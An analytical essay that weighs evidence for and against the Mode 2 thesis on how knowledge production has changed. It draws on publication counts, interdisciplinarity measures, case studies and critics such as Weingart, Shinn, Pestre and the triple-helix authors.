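Canada produced only about 4 per cent of the world's papers, and one could argue that 1998 was too early to judge a forecast from 1994. *Vanishing industries and the rising monopoly of universities in published research* (Larivière, Macaluso and colleagues, 2018) addressed both objections by analysing 28 million papers published worldwide between 1980 and 2014. It also divided the credit for each paper among the addresses listed, so that a growing number of partners doesn't inflate the total. A paper with three university addresses, one industrial and one governmental counts as 0.6 of a university paper, 0.2 of an industrial paper and 0.2 of a governmental paper.

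Larivière and colleagues found that universities' share of papers had risen and every other sector's had fallen. Times Higher Education's *Tech giants lagging on publishing record* reports that universities' share was close to 80 per cent by 2014, about ten points higher than in 1980, while industry's had halved to about 3 per cent. In engineering and technology, where a supporter of the thesis might most expect companies to gain ground, the researchers found that industry's share dropped from 25 to 3 per cent. Companies also became much more dependent on academics when they did publish, writing 21 per cent of their papers with universities in 1980 and 76 per cent in 2014.

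For published research, this is close to the opposite of what Gibbons and colleagues forecast. The world count is only a partly independent test, since Larivière had also worked on the Canadian one and the same Montreal observatory took part in both. But other studies have similar findings. In *The Globalization of Science* (2024), the academic sector has the largest share of publications, ahead of government and companies. *The relative impact of private research on scientific advancement* (2020) reports that between 2010 and 2017 Italian companies wrote about two-thirds of their engineering papers, and almost four-fifths of their clinical medicine papers, with universities or public research organisations. AI research is an exception, according to *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), because firms have greatly increased their presence there.

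The universities' own papers give a different impression of how far collaboration has gone. Purnell (2024), in *Transdisciplinary research*, examined academic papers from 2013 to 2022 in Dimensions, a broader index. The number written with industry grew by nearly 40 per cent, but academic output grew faster, so their share of it fell by 16 per cent. The share written with non-profit organisations also fell slightly, although the number rose by almost 60 per cent. Only papers written with government increased their share, by 3 per cent.

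This doesn't contradict Larivière and colleagues, because the denominators differ. A company that writes eight of its ten papers with a university depends heavily on academics, but those eight papers are less than 0.2% of the output of a university that publishes 5,000 a year. Collaboration can therefore be normal for companies but marginal for universities, which fits badly with the Mode 2 claim that work across organisations is reshaping universities.

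Purnell's counting rule may exaggerate the decline. A paper counts as joint only if each side supplies at least a fifth of the author affiliations, so one company affiliation among 25 does not qualify. As author lists lengthen, more papers with a single company participant will fall below the threshold, even if companies take part as often as before. But the same rule applied to government papers, and their share did not fall.

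The national results also depend on how organisations are classified. Among the 25 countries with the most academic papers, China and Belgium had the largest increases in the share written with industry. China's biggest industrial partner was the State Grid Corporation, whose joint papers rose from 682 to 3,295, and Purnell concedes that it could be considered part of the government. In Belgium, more than 300 of the joint papers in 2022 came from two organisations. One was Sciensano, Belgium's public health institute, which the registry used for the count lists as a company. Some of the apparent increase in work with industry in these countries may therefore be public bodies working with each other.

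### More disciplines, mostly nearby

Addresses contain little information about transdisciplinarity, so testing for it requires another measure. Porter and Rafols (2009), in *Is science becoming more interdisciplinary?*, sorted the journals that each article cited by discipline. They compared articles from 1975, 1985, 1995 and 2005 in six fields, including mathematics, neuroscience and biotechnology. Over the thirty years, the number of disciplines cited per article grew by about half, and the number of authors per article by about three-quarters.

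An article can cite more disciplines simply because its reference list is longer, or because it cites close neighbours. Porter and Rafols therefore also calculated what they call an integration score:

$$I = 1 - \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the proportion of an article's references that go to discipline $i$, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of disciplines $i$ and $j$. The similarity is 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same discipline and close to 0 when articles rarely cite the two together. An article that divides its references equally between two unrelated disciplines scores 0.5. If the two disciplines have a similarity of 0.8, the article scores 0.1. An article that cites a single discipline scores zero.

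In most of the fields, this score rose by only about 5 per cent on average. The average neuroscience article cited 8.9 disciplines in 1975 and 13.4 in 2005, but its score rose only from 0.620 to 0.637. Over the same period, its reference list grew from 29 items to 47, and the proportion of its citations that were to neuroscience rose from 25 to 30 per cent. Mathematics had a much larger relative increase, of 39 per cent, but from a very low starting point.

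These results give the thesis only modest support. Transdisciplinarity requires a shared framework, and a hydrologist can cite an agronomist without the two agreeing on what the problem is. The measure could also miss a new framework whose authors cite little earlier work. But if transdisciplinary research had become a large part of these six fields, one would expect their articles to draw on distant disciplines much more than before, and by 2005 they did so only a little more.

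### Results that never reach a journal

These counts all leave out research not published in journals, including knowledge that only the participants carry with them. Purnell points out that companies publish only a fraction of their findings and that governments often issue reports and guidelines that the databases don't include. Consultancies and think-tanks, which are prominent in the 1994 account, must be among the worst covered. Secrecy can also affect academics. Purnell cites a 2015 German study in which scientists with industrial sponsors experienced more than twice as much delay and secrecy.

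Godin and Gingras anticipated the objection and replied that the other sectors were also publishing more, that researchers everywhere try to get into the best journals to be visible, and that informal and contractual collaboration had probably grown along with the joint articles. This was a reasonable guess in 1999, but it holds up poorly for industry. Larivière and colleagues found that American companies' papers fell from more than 15,500 in the early 1990s to fewer than 9,900 in 2014, while industry's share of American spending on research and development was fairly stable. Industry's share of American patents rose from 73.7 per cent in 1976 to 87.6 per cent in 2014, mainly at the expense of individual inventors. Bell Laboratories published five times as many papers as it registered patents for most of the 1980s, but by 2014 the ratio had reversed. Apple has published no more than ten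 papers in any year since 1998, but registered 2,200 patents in 2014.

Larivière and colleagues conclude that companies are still doing research but sharing less of it. If so, industry's declining share of papers is a poor guide to its share of research and does not refute the forecast.

A rough calculation shows how much unpublished research there would have to be for the forecast to be right. In the Canadian count for 1995, universities had 21,008 credits and the other sectors had 9,877. If "a small part" means a fifth, and all university results appeared in journals, the other sectors would have needed about 74,000 further results of similar weight, or between seven and eight unpublished results for every published one. Some companies may well have a ratio that high, but it seems much less likely for government laboratories and hospitals, whose researchers publish routinely. Even a ratio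 that high would show displacement only if it had been considerably lower in 1980.

The universities' share of papers may also overstate their share of research. Universities increasingly reward academics for publishing, while companies have no similar reason to do so, and an academic who splits one project into three articles raises the universities' total without adding knowledge. *What can bibliometrics tell us about changes in the mode of knowledge production?* suggests that publication counts themselves may have contributed to this, as authors try to raise their scores. Some of the growth in university papers could therefore result from the audit and evaluation that Nowotny and colleagues list among the origins of Mode 2.

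However, relying on unpublished work creates a problem for defenders of the thesis. Research that a company keeps secret until it files a patent has a context of application, but its results don't spread through a network of participants, and outsiders can hardly hold the company to account for work they know nothing about. If most of the missing results are of this kind, they support the displacement claim but aren't good examples of Mode 2.

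### Other ways to count

The objection makes the forecast harder to test, but the forecast is untestable only if its defenders never specify where the missing research is and how to estimate it. Spending is an obvious alternative to counting papers, and it supports the thesis somewhat better. Godin and Gingras report that public funds paid for 40.9 per cent of research and development in OECD countries in 1986 and 34.5 per cent in 1995, while industry's share grew. But companies already carried out most American research and development in 1980, measured by spending. If Gibbons and colleagues meant research and development when they wrote of knowledge production, universities were a small part of it before the supposed change was complete, and the forecast mostly described what had already happened. A count of where people with doctorates work would test their argument about surplus researchers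 more directly.

Another possible test is to count citations to sources outside the journals. Hicks and Wang (2013) report in *The New York Times as a Resource for Mode 2* that academic journals cite the newspaper more often than they cite the *American Sociological Review*. This may indicate some exchange between research and public debate, although a researcher can cite a newspaper for a date or a quotation without being answerable to its readers.

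The milder claim that Mode 2 is reshaping universities from within is much harder to test with addresses, because a department that converted entirely to Mode 2 would keep the same address. Godin and Gingras offer some indirect evidence, using expert ratings of journals from 1 for very applied to 4 for very fundamental. Canadian academics' joint articles with other sectors appeared in more applied journals than their other work, but the average rating for all university articles was 3.1 in both 1980 and 1995, even though joint work had more than doubled. The joint articles also did not generally appear in less-cited journals, and 49 of the 100 most productive Canadian researchers collaborated with industry. Academics seem to have taken on more partners without giving up the kinds of research and journals their peers already valued.

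Even this evidence concerns only where articles appeared, not who chose the problem or decided whether the answer was good enough. *What can bibliometrics tell us about changes in the mode of knowledge production?* calls the empirical evidence on the thesis "at best, rather ambiguous". That is fair to the thesis as a whole but too generous to the forecast about universities. Publication indexes record almost nothing about reflexivity, accountability or new forms of quality control. In the example of the polluted wells, the farmers who influenced what the team measured would probably not be listed as authors. If the hydrologist wrote up the results alone, the article would look the same in the database as one about a gap in the theory of flow through chalk.

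## Whether the five attributes form a single mode

Publication counts measure one or two of the five attributes at a time, but Gibbons and colleagues claim that the attributes together make up one way of producing knowledge. If they are wrong, research could still have become more applied, more collaborative and more open to outsiders, but for unrelated reasons and at different times in different fields.

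*The New Production of Knowledge* says that the attributes "do when they appear together have a coherence", which gives the new mode its stability (p. 8). Taken literally, this concerns only research that already has all five, and it could be true even if such research were rare. The claim that there has been a single transformation requires something stronger: the attributes must occur together often, so that a project with two or three of them is likely to have the rest.

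Projects with all five attributes can become much more common even if the attributes are unconnected. Suppose that each attribute was present in 30 per cent of projects in 1960 and 50 per cent in 1990, and that having one attribute made a project no more likely to have another. The proportion with all five would then have risen from $0.3^5$, or about 0.2 per cent, to $0.5^5$, or about 3 per cent. Someone collecting examples of Mode 2 could easily mistake this thirteenfold increase for the emergence of a single mode. Evidence for a single mode would be a proportion well above 3 per cent in 1990, with correspondingly fewer projects that had only some of the five.

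### Attributes that come apart

Laurens Hessels and Harro van Lente doubt that the five attributes form a single mode. In *The Mixed Blessing of Mode 2 Knowledge Production* (2010), they credit the concept with helping scholars and policy-makers to understand profound changes in science, but complain that it conflates "interrelated yet independent trends". They must mean that each trend can occur without the others, not that the trends are uncorrelated, since trends that influence one another will usually be correlated to some extent. Klangboonkrong (2015), in *Modes of knowledge production*, attributes the same worry about coherence to Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, who raised it in 2000.

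Suppose, for example, that a university laboratory employs engineers, materials scientists and surgeons to design a heart valve that will last longer in patients. They work out the design together, and none of them could have produced it alone. But they all work for the same university, and other specialists judge their grant applications and papers as usual. The research is applied and transdisciplinary, but it has little else in common with Mode 2.

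Real cases can also have some of the five attributes without the others. In a late-stage drug trial, a company pays, dozens of hospitals recruit patients, and a regulator examines the results. The protocol fixes everyone's job before the first patient enrols, so an observer can fairly easily separate the statisticians' contribution from the cardiologists'. Ethics committees protect the participants but rarely choose the research question.

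The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers working together in government laboratories, universities and companies such as DuPont. Their work was judged more by whether the bomb exploded than by peer review. Yet the public and most of Congress did not know the project existed. In June 1945 some of its scientists in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which argued against using the bomb on Japan without warning. They were being reflexive in much the sense that Gibbons and colleagues intend, but no outsider could hold them to account, so even reflexivity and social accountability, the two parts of a single attribute, can occur separately. Secret weapons research is hardly a marginal exception, and Nowotny and colleagues themselves mention that highly prescriptive defence programmes have existed for some time.

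Patient-led research can have the opposite combination. Sharon and Patrick Terry founded PXE International in 1995, after doctors diagnosed their two children with pseudoxanthoma elasticum, an inherited disease that damages the skin, eyes and blood vessels. The organisation collected blood and tissue samples and set conditions for researchers who wanted to use them. Geneticists identified the gene responsible in 2000, and Sharon Terry is a named inventor on the patent. The scientists were unusually directly answerable to the people their work affected, but geneticists still decided whether the evidence about the gene was good enough and published it in ordinary journals.

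| Research | Context of application | Transdisciplinarity | Diversity of sites | Reflexivity and accountability | New quality control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University heart-valve laboratory | Yes | Yes | No | Little | No |
| Late-stage drug trial | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly, to regulators and ethics committees | Partly |
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some reflexivity, no public accountability | Yes |
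| PXE International's gene research | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes | Mostly peers |

Four hand-picked cases can't show how often the attributes occur together, but they do raise a difficulty for the mechanism that is supposed to connect the attributes. In that mechanism, a context of application leads to mixed teams and new quality control, and these lead to accountability. The Manhattan Project had every step except accountability, because secrecy kept outsiders from having any say. PXE International had accountability without much new quality control, because parents could decide who used the samples but still needed geneticists to interpret them. The mechanism therefore also seems to require that outsiders know about the work and are competent to judge it.

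Some of the trends behind Mode 2 can work against each other. In *Changing struggles for relevance in eight fields of natural science*, Hessels, van Lente and colleagues (2011) found that in Dutch academic research, pressure to publish more can counteract pressure to be useful. Universities face both pressures partly because funders want to know what their money achieves. An agricultural scientist who has to produce four papers by the next evaluation may well put off a six-year farm trial. Accountability through audits can thus weaken the context of application, while accountability to farmers would presumably strengthen it, yet the single attribute "social accountability" covers both.

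### Studying the claims one at a time

In their 2008 review, Hessels and van Lente proposed splitting the thesis into its five main claims and investigating each on its own. Someone studying chemistry, for example, would ask whether more of its problems now come from users and, separately, whether users have more influence over which results chemists accept. The two answers could differ from each other and from the answers for ecology, and neither would count for or against Mode 2 as a whole.

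The Mode 2 thesis would look less well supported if its five attributes were assessed separately, because good evidence for one tends to improve the standing of the rest when they share a label. The growth of research networks, for instance, is well documented, but it isn't evidence that farmers or patients have any more say than before. Klangboonkrong reports that, according to the 2008 review, about 80 per cent of more than 1,000 articles that cited Mode 2 treated it as an accepted account, often in a passing remark in the introduction or conclusion.

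Studying the attributes separately is a sensible way to begin, because it forces researchers to define each one well enough to recognise it. But five studies of five attributes in five different samples could not show whether the attributes go together. The claim that they form a single mode remains untested unless researchers combine the results.

Klangboonkrong tried another division, between the ends of research (whom it has to satisfy) and its means (how people organise and judge it). If the attributes of Mode 2 go together, research that has to satisfy people outside the university should also use Mode 2 means. Klangboonkrong interviewed 18 British academics who had founded companies to exploit their research, and analysed the evidence that 72 expert witnesses gave to parliamentary select committees. Both groups accepted that science should benefit outsiders, but still relied on peer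 review and on research that specialists had chosen.

Their reason was that nobody can reliably predict which research will be useful. Before anyone has found a solution, a funder usually can't tell whether it will compete in the market, but other specialists can at least say whether the proposed method might work. In the polluted wells example, farmers could judge the team's recommendations after a season or two, but they would have trouble judging a proposal to model groundwater. Klangboonkrong concludes that peer review is the only form of quality control that funders can apply systematically beforehand.

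The study is good evidence that people can pursue Mode 2 ends by Mode 1 means, but weaker evidence that they have to, because academic scientists have an obvious interest in telling a committee that they should choose the projects. Klangboonkrong also acknowledges that other groups might describe the relation between the two modes differently.

### Losing track of who is who

Terry Shinn, a historian and sociologist of science, thinks the problem goes deeper than the list of attributes. In *La Triple Hélice y la Nueva Producción del Conocimiento*, Shinn (2002) complains that the 1994 book is not connected to any sociological theory, whether Durkheim's, Weber's, Bourdieu's or anyone else's, and neither defines nor applies its main sociological concepts. Without a theory, he argues, the book gives researchers nothing to investigate. He counted 98 citations of it between January 1995 and June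 1999, but found little research that built on it. The exceptions he mentions are a group in Amsterdam working on biotechnology and health care, and Roland Waast's research on how scientific work in Africa has changed since 1960. He regretted the lack of further research because he thought the thesis might teach us about communities of sick or disabled people, who can influence which research is done for them and how others evaluate it.

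Shinn is a little unfair here. Gibbons and colleagues did offer an explanation, which is that a surplus of trained researchers met a growing demand for expertise. This explains reasonably well why research spread to new sites and paid attention to users, but not why researchers should become more reflexive, or why users who pay for an answer should also want to change the standards for judging it. For those attributes, the book mostly describes a tendency and gives examples. Nowotny and colleagues later accepted that the book lacked an adequate social theory, and wrote *Re-Thinking Science* partly to supply one.

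Shinn's other objection is stronger against the sequel than against the 1994 book. He describes the Mode 2 authors as radically opposed to differentiation, by which he means that they minimise or deny the boundaries between academic, industrial, political and social bodies. This exaggerates the position of the 1994 book, which lists universities, government agencies, industrial laboratories and consultancies as different kinds of site. But Nowotny and colleagues wrote in 2001 that science, society, culture and perhaps the economy had "ceased to be distinctive and distinguishable" (p. 1). They presented this as an implication of the first book and called it hardly a bold claim.

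If companies and universities could literally no longer be told apart, much of the thesis would be impossible to test. To find out whether companies do more research with universities than they used to, researchers have to decide which organisations are companies and which are universities, and apply the same rule in both years. Without that distinction, a joint paper would no longer show two kinds of organisation working together. The thesis would also lose one of its own attributes, because the sites of research would have become less diverse. A company laboratory adds to their diversity only because it differs from a university department, for example in what it may keep secret or who can close it down.

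One can accept that roles overlap and still keep the categories. Universities sometimes organise regional innovation, and companies produce much new knowledge, but *The Triple Helix Model and the Knowledge-Based Economy* points out that the main missions of universities, industry and government remain institutionally, and to some extent legally, defined. These distinctions help in interpreting patents, which give legal protection but can also indicate new knowledge or economic value. A university that doubles its patents in ten years might have made more inventions, hired more lawyers or found more licensees. An analyst who treats law, science and the market as one domain has no reason to separate these possibilities. Leydesdorff and Meyer (2009), in *The Scientometrics of a Triple Helix of University-Industry-Government Relations*, similarly argue that the relations of science to industry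 and government bring in measures beyond publications, patents and citations, such as regressions that estimate how much knowledge contributes to economic development.

Nowotny and colleagues could reply that they meant only that boundaries can blur by degrees. One could measure this by counting the people who hold posts in both a company and a university, or by comparing how long companies and universities delay publication. But these measures need the old categories as a baseline, and Nowotny and colleagues did not seem keen on such measurement. In 2001 they wrote that one weakness of their first book was that readers could assess it "purely in narrowly empirical terms", and gave Hicks and Katz's publication counts as an example. This is an odd regret, because the book's introduction says there is "sufficient empirical evidence" that new practices are emerging (p. 3).

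### The core of science

The epistemic claim might still hold if all of this is right, because standards of knowledge could change even if the attributes varied separately. Two later statements by the people who proposed Mode 2 seem to conflict over whether those standards have changed.

*Re-Thinking Science* compares two pictures of where society is heading and asks how well each fits Mode 2. The first is the Knowledge Society, which Nowotny and colleagues trace to Daniel Bell's work of the 1970s on post-industrialism, where theoretical knowledge and skilled workers become the main economic resource. On page 16 they write that this account endorses the idea of radical change in the organisation of research but "offers little support for the assertion that core epistemologies and methodologies are also changing". Jacob mistook the account for their own and read the sentence as a concession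 to their critics, which it does resemble out of context. The second picture is Ulrich Beck's Risk Society, in which industry produces dangers that it can't control and scepticism extends to science itself. On the next page, Nowotny and colleagues say that Beck's account can arguably be said to support new epistemologies, although they find it too disruptive to fit Mode 2 in other ways.

They therefore did not concede that the core of science was unchanged. They came closer to a concession earlier on the same page, where they found little evidence that the Knowledge Society had weakened the hegemony of universities. This finding bears on the displacement claim and agrees with the publication counts. However, they added that one could argue that universities' values and practices had changed radically.

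In 2003 Nowotny and colleagues wrote that the epistemological core of science, meaning the values in which it is ultimately rooted, "may be a mirage" (p. 191). This doesn't contradict page 16, since a remark about what Bell's theory supports is compatible with almost any view of the core. Even a reader who takes page 16 as a concession can accept both statements, because the core can't change if it doesn't exist.

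But reconciling them this way weakens the epistemic claim, which depends on science having changed. If science never had a settled core, Mode 2 can't have replaced it, and one can say at most that a long-standing variety in standards has widened or become easier to see.

Nowotny and colleagues also give rather weak reasons for suspecting that the core is a mirage. They say that it is often empty, as when other cultures adopt scientific ideas mainly as technical artefacts and ignore the values that came with them. But people can use a transistor without caring how physicists test a theory, so this is little evidence about whether physicists share any values. They also say that the core is more usually crowded with competing epistemologies. This is more persuasive, since a particle physicist and a field ecologist do establish their findings in very different ways. Yet both would reject a result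 based on invented data, so researchers can use different methods and still share some standards. Nowotny and colleagues seem to need some shared standards themselves. *Re-Thinking Science* insists that people can and must still distinguish good research from bad in Mode 2 (p. 17), and whatever they use to do so will serve much the same purpose as a core.

Jacob objects to the supposed concession that the organisation of science has changed radically but its epistemology has not. Jacob argues that this tacitly accepts that the epistemology of science is "hermetically sealed off" from its social arrangements. A large body of work in the social studies of science has found the opposite. Jacob adds that the concession would leave researchers' daily experience unexplained, since even those in Mode 1 were losing the social and intellectual stability that Gibbons and colleagues attributed to them.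 In some places, for instance, contracts of three to five years were replacing tenure.

Jacob's argument counters the view that organisation could never affect standards of knowledge. A scientist with a three-year contract may avoid questions that take ten years to answer, and if a whole field does the same, some kinds of evidence will become scarce. But the argument shows only that such an influence is possible. A particular change in funding could still leave the standards of proof unchanged. Klangboonkrong accordingly finds it problematic to assume that institutional change necessarily brings epistemic change. It apparently didn't for the spinout founders, who had changed their aims a good deal but their view of peer review very little.

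AIDS research in the United States is a better case for Jacob. In the late 1980s, activists objected to drug trials that excluded people who were taking other medicines. Researchers wanted uniform groups so that they could isolate a drug's effect, while the activists argued that the results would then apply to few patients. Some biostatisticians agreed with the activists, and by the early 1990s activists had seats on federal trial committees and many trials had broader entry rules. Outsiders had helped to change what specialists regarded as a well-designed trial, which goes further than choosing the topic. But statisticians still decided whether a difference between two groups was larger than chance would produce, and some had favoured broader trials before the activists arrived. The epistemic claim is plausible for cases like this one, where outsiders knew something relevant that the specialists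 had overlooked, but neither of the two books shows that such cases have become common.

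## How the critics explain the changes instead

The American AIDS trials changed during a political dispute about who should get experimental drugs. In *From "Finalization" to "Mode 2"* (1997), one of the earlier detailed replies to the thesis, the German sociologist of science Peter Weingart argues that most of the changes Gibbons and colleagues noticed happened in fields like this, where research feeds directly into public decisions. Other critics looked for the cause in the relations between universities, industry and government, in the rise and decline of different kinds of research, or in political choices about who should own knowledge. All of them accept that something changed, so they have to explain what so many readers recognised in the 1994 book.

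### Science in politics and politics in science

Weingart concluded in 1997 that some of the supposedly new attributes had always been part of ordinary research, and that others were marginal. He found close matches to Mode 2 only in environmental research, risk research and technology assessment, which studies what a new technology might do to society. Even there, he thought the work was still disciplinary, despite appearances. He explained these fields by two linked processes, in which politics relies more on science and science becomes politicised as a result. *Competitive Cooperation*, a historical study of German science organisations, also finds both processes in West Germany from the 1960s, when ministries hoped that scientific advice would help them plan.

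The loop starts with governments depending on scientists to discover problems as well as solve them. In a 2002 article in the journal EMBO Reports, Weingart points out that pollution reached the political agenda only after scientists had found the pesticide DDT in the food chain. Once a decision depends on such evidence, everyone with a stake in it needs experts and chooses ones who will support their position. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in 1979, scientists contradicted one another in public, and many people concluded that each side had recruited its own experts. The disputes also showed how much was still unknown. But governments have no alternative to scientific advice, so they keep asking for it, and the loop continues. *Scientific expertise and political accountability*, also by Weingart, treats this as a paradox because expertise loses authority while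 policy-makers keep the same arrangements for obtaining it.

Scientists can create political demand for their research themselves. In 1986 the German Physical Society warned of a climate catastrophe, and the magazine Der Spiegel printed a picture of Cologne cathedral sinking into the sea. A commission set up the next year recommended cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 25 to 30 per cent by 2005, parliament committed itself to 25 per cent, and climate researchers gained permanent institutions and funding. Weingart thinks that new fields regularly begin this way and later become more specialised, more abstract and less relevant to the original problem. If so, what looks like Mode 2 may be an early stage of a field that will end up in Mode 1. Climate research is a weak example of the later stage, though, because governments still use its projections.

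Politicians also try to control the advice they get. Weingart (2019), in *How Robust Is "Socially Robust Knowledge"?*, describes a Green minister in Germany who thought the country's biosafety commission too friendly to genetically modified crops. Her ministry split the commission into two panels. One kept the old remit, and the other dealt with the distribution of modified products and had to consider ethics and the protection of consumers and conventional farming. Gibbons and colleagues could call this quality control by mixed criteria. Weingart thinks the ministry wanted different advice but still needed a scientific body's reputation, which it could borrow only if people continued to regard science as separate from politics.

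He explains the separation by functional differentiation, the sociological idea that science, politics and the economy each have their own function and their own tests of success. As long as society works like this, he argues, the boundaries between them cannot blur. He takes the many metaphors for crossing these boundaries, such as "trading zones", as a sign that they are ironclad. That argument is weak, because people would also invent metaphors for boundaries that were disappearing. The biosafety commission is better evidence, since the ministry assigned the new criteria to a separate panel.

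A defender of the thesis could reply that Weingart has confirmed it. If research is changing, one would expect the change to appear first where science, politics and the public overlap, and established disciplines to resist it. Whether this reply works depends on how quickly policy-related fields are growing as a share of all research, which Weingart leaves open.

The restriction to policy-related fields also leaves out commerce. Biotechnology companies changed university biology a great deal, and their influence did not depend on disputes over scientific advice. By 2002 Weingart himself listed commercialisation and the pursuit of media attention alongside politics as trends that reduce the distance between science and society. He added that the media use public acceptance as a criterion in addition to truth. According to the publisher's summary of *Die Stunde der Wahrheit?* (2005), the shrinking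 distance even changes the concept of knowledge. This wider account explains more than the 1997 article did, but is much harder to distinguish from Mode 2.

The "finalization" in Weingart's title is a thesis that Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn developed in Germany in the 1970s. Mayntz and Schimank (1998), in *Linking Theory and Practice*, explain that it divides the development of a field into three phases. While researchers are still looking for a basic theory or building it up, outside demands tend to do harm. Once the theory is mature, it can develop in several equally interesting directions, and researchers need outside demands to choose among them. In fluid mechanics, for example, the basic equations date from the nineteenth century, and aircraft designers later helped determine which flows people studied. Defenders of scientific autonomy attacked the thesis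 so fiercely that calm discussion was almost impossible. Later studies of energy, environmental and cancer research supported its main idea but suggested that its phases are less distinct. The "old wine" in Weingart's title is presumably the idea that practical goals can guide the development of theory. Weingart remarked that policy-makers in the 1990s warmly received an idea that had caused a scandal twenty years before. One advantage of the older thesis over Mode 2 is that it specifies when outside direction should work.

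### The triple helix and its missing layer

The triple helix is broader than Weingart's 1997 account because it applies to innovation in general. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff developed it in the mid-1990s from Etzkowitz's interest in university–industry relations and Leydesdorff's in evolutionary models. The three strands are universities, which produce new knowledge, industry, which produces wealth, and government, which produces rules. In *Can "The Public" Be Considered as a Fourth Helix in University-Industry-Government Relations?*, Leydesdorff and Etzkowitz describe an "overlay" of negotiations among the three that reshapes the institutions underneath. In Mode 2, as they read it, the overlay has instead nearly dissolved the boundaries between them.

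The bridge between Denmark and Sweden, which opened in 2000, shows how this might work. Suppose a researcher in Lund has an idea for a drug and finds an investor in Copenhagen. The university's rules on patents, the investor's timetable and the two governments' regulations don't fit together, so the parties negotiate. The university may set up an office to handle such deals, and a government may change a regulation. These changes produce new mismatches, and the negotiations start again. Lawton Smith and Leydesdorff argue in *The Triple Helix in the context of global change* that two interacting forces can settle into an equilibrium but that three cannot be expected to, which is why the model predicts permanent transition.

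Shinn preferred this approach to Mode 2 because it kept the institutions distinct and encouraged case studies, but he had trouble identifying the extra layer. At a workshop in Paris in 1998, he asked which institutions embodied it and how it differed from the other three, and got no convincing reply. Two years later he found two different answers. An article by Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff placed the layer inside universities, while Etzkowitz told a conference in Rio de Janeiro that it was embodied in incubators, which help new companies get started. Their idea of an "endless transition" added to his doubts. If the important changes can be small adjustments within a single strand, Shinn asked, does the triple helix still exist as a separate thing? He also complained of a wide gap between the abstract theory and the case studies, with no intermediate mechanisms to connect them.

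Maureen O'Malley, Gordon McOuat and W. Ford Doolittle objected in 2002 that the model was so flexible that anything would fit it. Leydesdorff and Etzkowitz replied that it should be treated as a research tool, not as something that exists in the world. Their reply is reasonable if the model is only a checklist that reminds people to look at governments when they study companies, but then it doesn't explain why research changed.

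Leydesdorff and other researchers have since tried to measure the overlay. They take three facts about each firm in a country, namely its industry, its address and its size, as proxies for technology, government and the economy. They then calculate

$$T = H_x + H_y + H_z - H_{xy} - H_{xz} - H_{yz} + H_{xyz}$$

where $H_x$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about the industry of a randomly chosen firm, $H_{xy}$ is the uncertainty about its industry and address together, and so on. A negative $T$ indicates that the three fit together in a way that no two of them reveal. Suppose that half the firms make chemicals and half make software, half are in the north and half in the south, and half are large and half small. If no two of these facts are related, but any two determine the third, then $T = 3 - 6 + 2 = -1$ bit.

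Lawton Smith and Leydesdorff report that in the Netherlands the national level added to the synergy within regions, while in Germany the synergy appeared at the level of the federal states. Hungary had three regional systems but no additional synergy nationally. In the Netherlands and Germany, medium-technology firms contributed more than high-technology ones. These are real findings about economic geography, but none of the three variables concerns universities, and an address is a very weak proxy for a government. $T$ could be negative because large chemical firms locate near ports. The measure resolves the complaint that nobody could make the model precise, but it doesn't show that the firms' negotiations with universities and governments produced the pattern.

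### Research regimes and who gains from them

In *Regimes of science production and diffusion*, Marcovich and Shinn offer an alternative to the Mode 2 thesis that distinguishes four main regimes, each with its own history, division of labour, products and audience. In the disciplinary regime, researchers write mainly for colleagues in their field. In the utilitarian regime, they work on practical problems, as an engineer in a chemical company does. In the transitory regime, they move between the two for a while. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, fits fairly well here, since he worked on the Atlantic telegraph cable while he was a professor of physics in Glasgow. The research-technology regime produces general-purpose instruments, such as the ultracentrifuge, which biologists, chemists and companies can adapt to their own needs.

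The regimes have long existed side by side, but Godin and Trépanier explain that science policy often favours one over the others, a conclusion Shinn drew from research on the CNRS, France's national research organisation. If a ministry moves money into joint projects with industry, people who already work that way will do well, and some others will join them. Disciplinary research loses ground but continues, and a later ministry can restore its position. Someone who started watching just before the money moved might think a new mode of science had appeared. The same process in reverse would explain why the Connaught Laboratories lost favour at the University of Toronto in the 1960s.

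It is less clear that researchers sort themselves into regimes. According to Godin and Trépanier, Mathieu Albert and Paul Bernard studied two French-speaking sociology departments in Quebec and found that most professors borrowed from both Mode 1 and Mode 2. Assigning all of them to the transitory regime would explain very little, because that regime would then contain most of the professors. The regimes probably describe activities better than they describe people. They also do not explain why a government comes to favour one kind of research.

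In *Regimes of Knowledge Production in Society* (2003), the French historian Dominique Pestre accepts that relations between science and society changed dramatically in recent decades, but calls the contrast between the modes historically unconvincing and "too naturalistic and a-political". He means that Gibbons and colleagues describe the change as if it came about by itself, when it was chosen by people with the power to make it happen. An article of his, quoted in the interview *À propos du nouveau régime de production*, describes a new regime for producing, owning and regulating science that broke very sharply with the previous century and a half. On the size of the break, he is closer to Gibbons and colleagues than to Godin.

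For Shinn, a regime is a way of doing research, and several exist at once. In his project description for the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, Pestre also includes the economic, financial and legal arrangements around research, and gives the fight for control of new rice varieties as one example. American biotechnology shows why these arrangements matter. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living bacterium, and Congress let universities own inventions made with federal money. Gibbons and colleagues would explain the biotechnology companies that followed by a supply of trained biologists and a demand for drugs. But both existed before 1980, and the new rules helped determine who could make money from bringing them together.

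Nowotny and colleagues largely accepted this criticism. In 2003 they called the neglect of power relationships "one of the most significant weaknesses in both our books" and said that Pestre's article helped to remedy it. They did not work out what the admission meant for the rest of the thesis, though it affects more than they suggest. In the town with polluted wells, a fertiliser company might pay for most of the research and make sure that nobody studies whether farmers could use less fertiliser. The researchers could still come from several disciplines and organisations, consult the residents and judge the results by cost. Checking the project against the five attributes would not show that the company had decided which solutions the other participants could consider.

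Weingart and Shinn had similar worries about the sequel, *Re-Thinking Science*. Weingart warned that if science has to answer to "society" in general, lobbies with enough money and staff will speak for society. Shinn feared that merging science, industry and politics could make it easy for a totalitarian movement to control all three. Shinn's scenario seems far-fetched as a forecast, but both were asking who would make the final decisions once the boundaries between science and the rest of society had gone, and the book said little about this.

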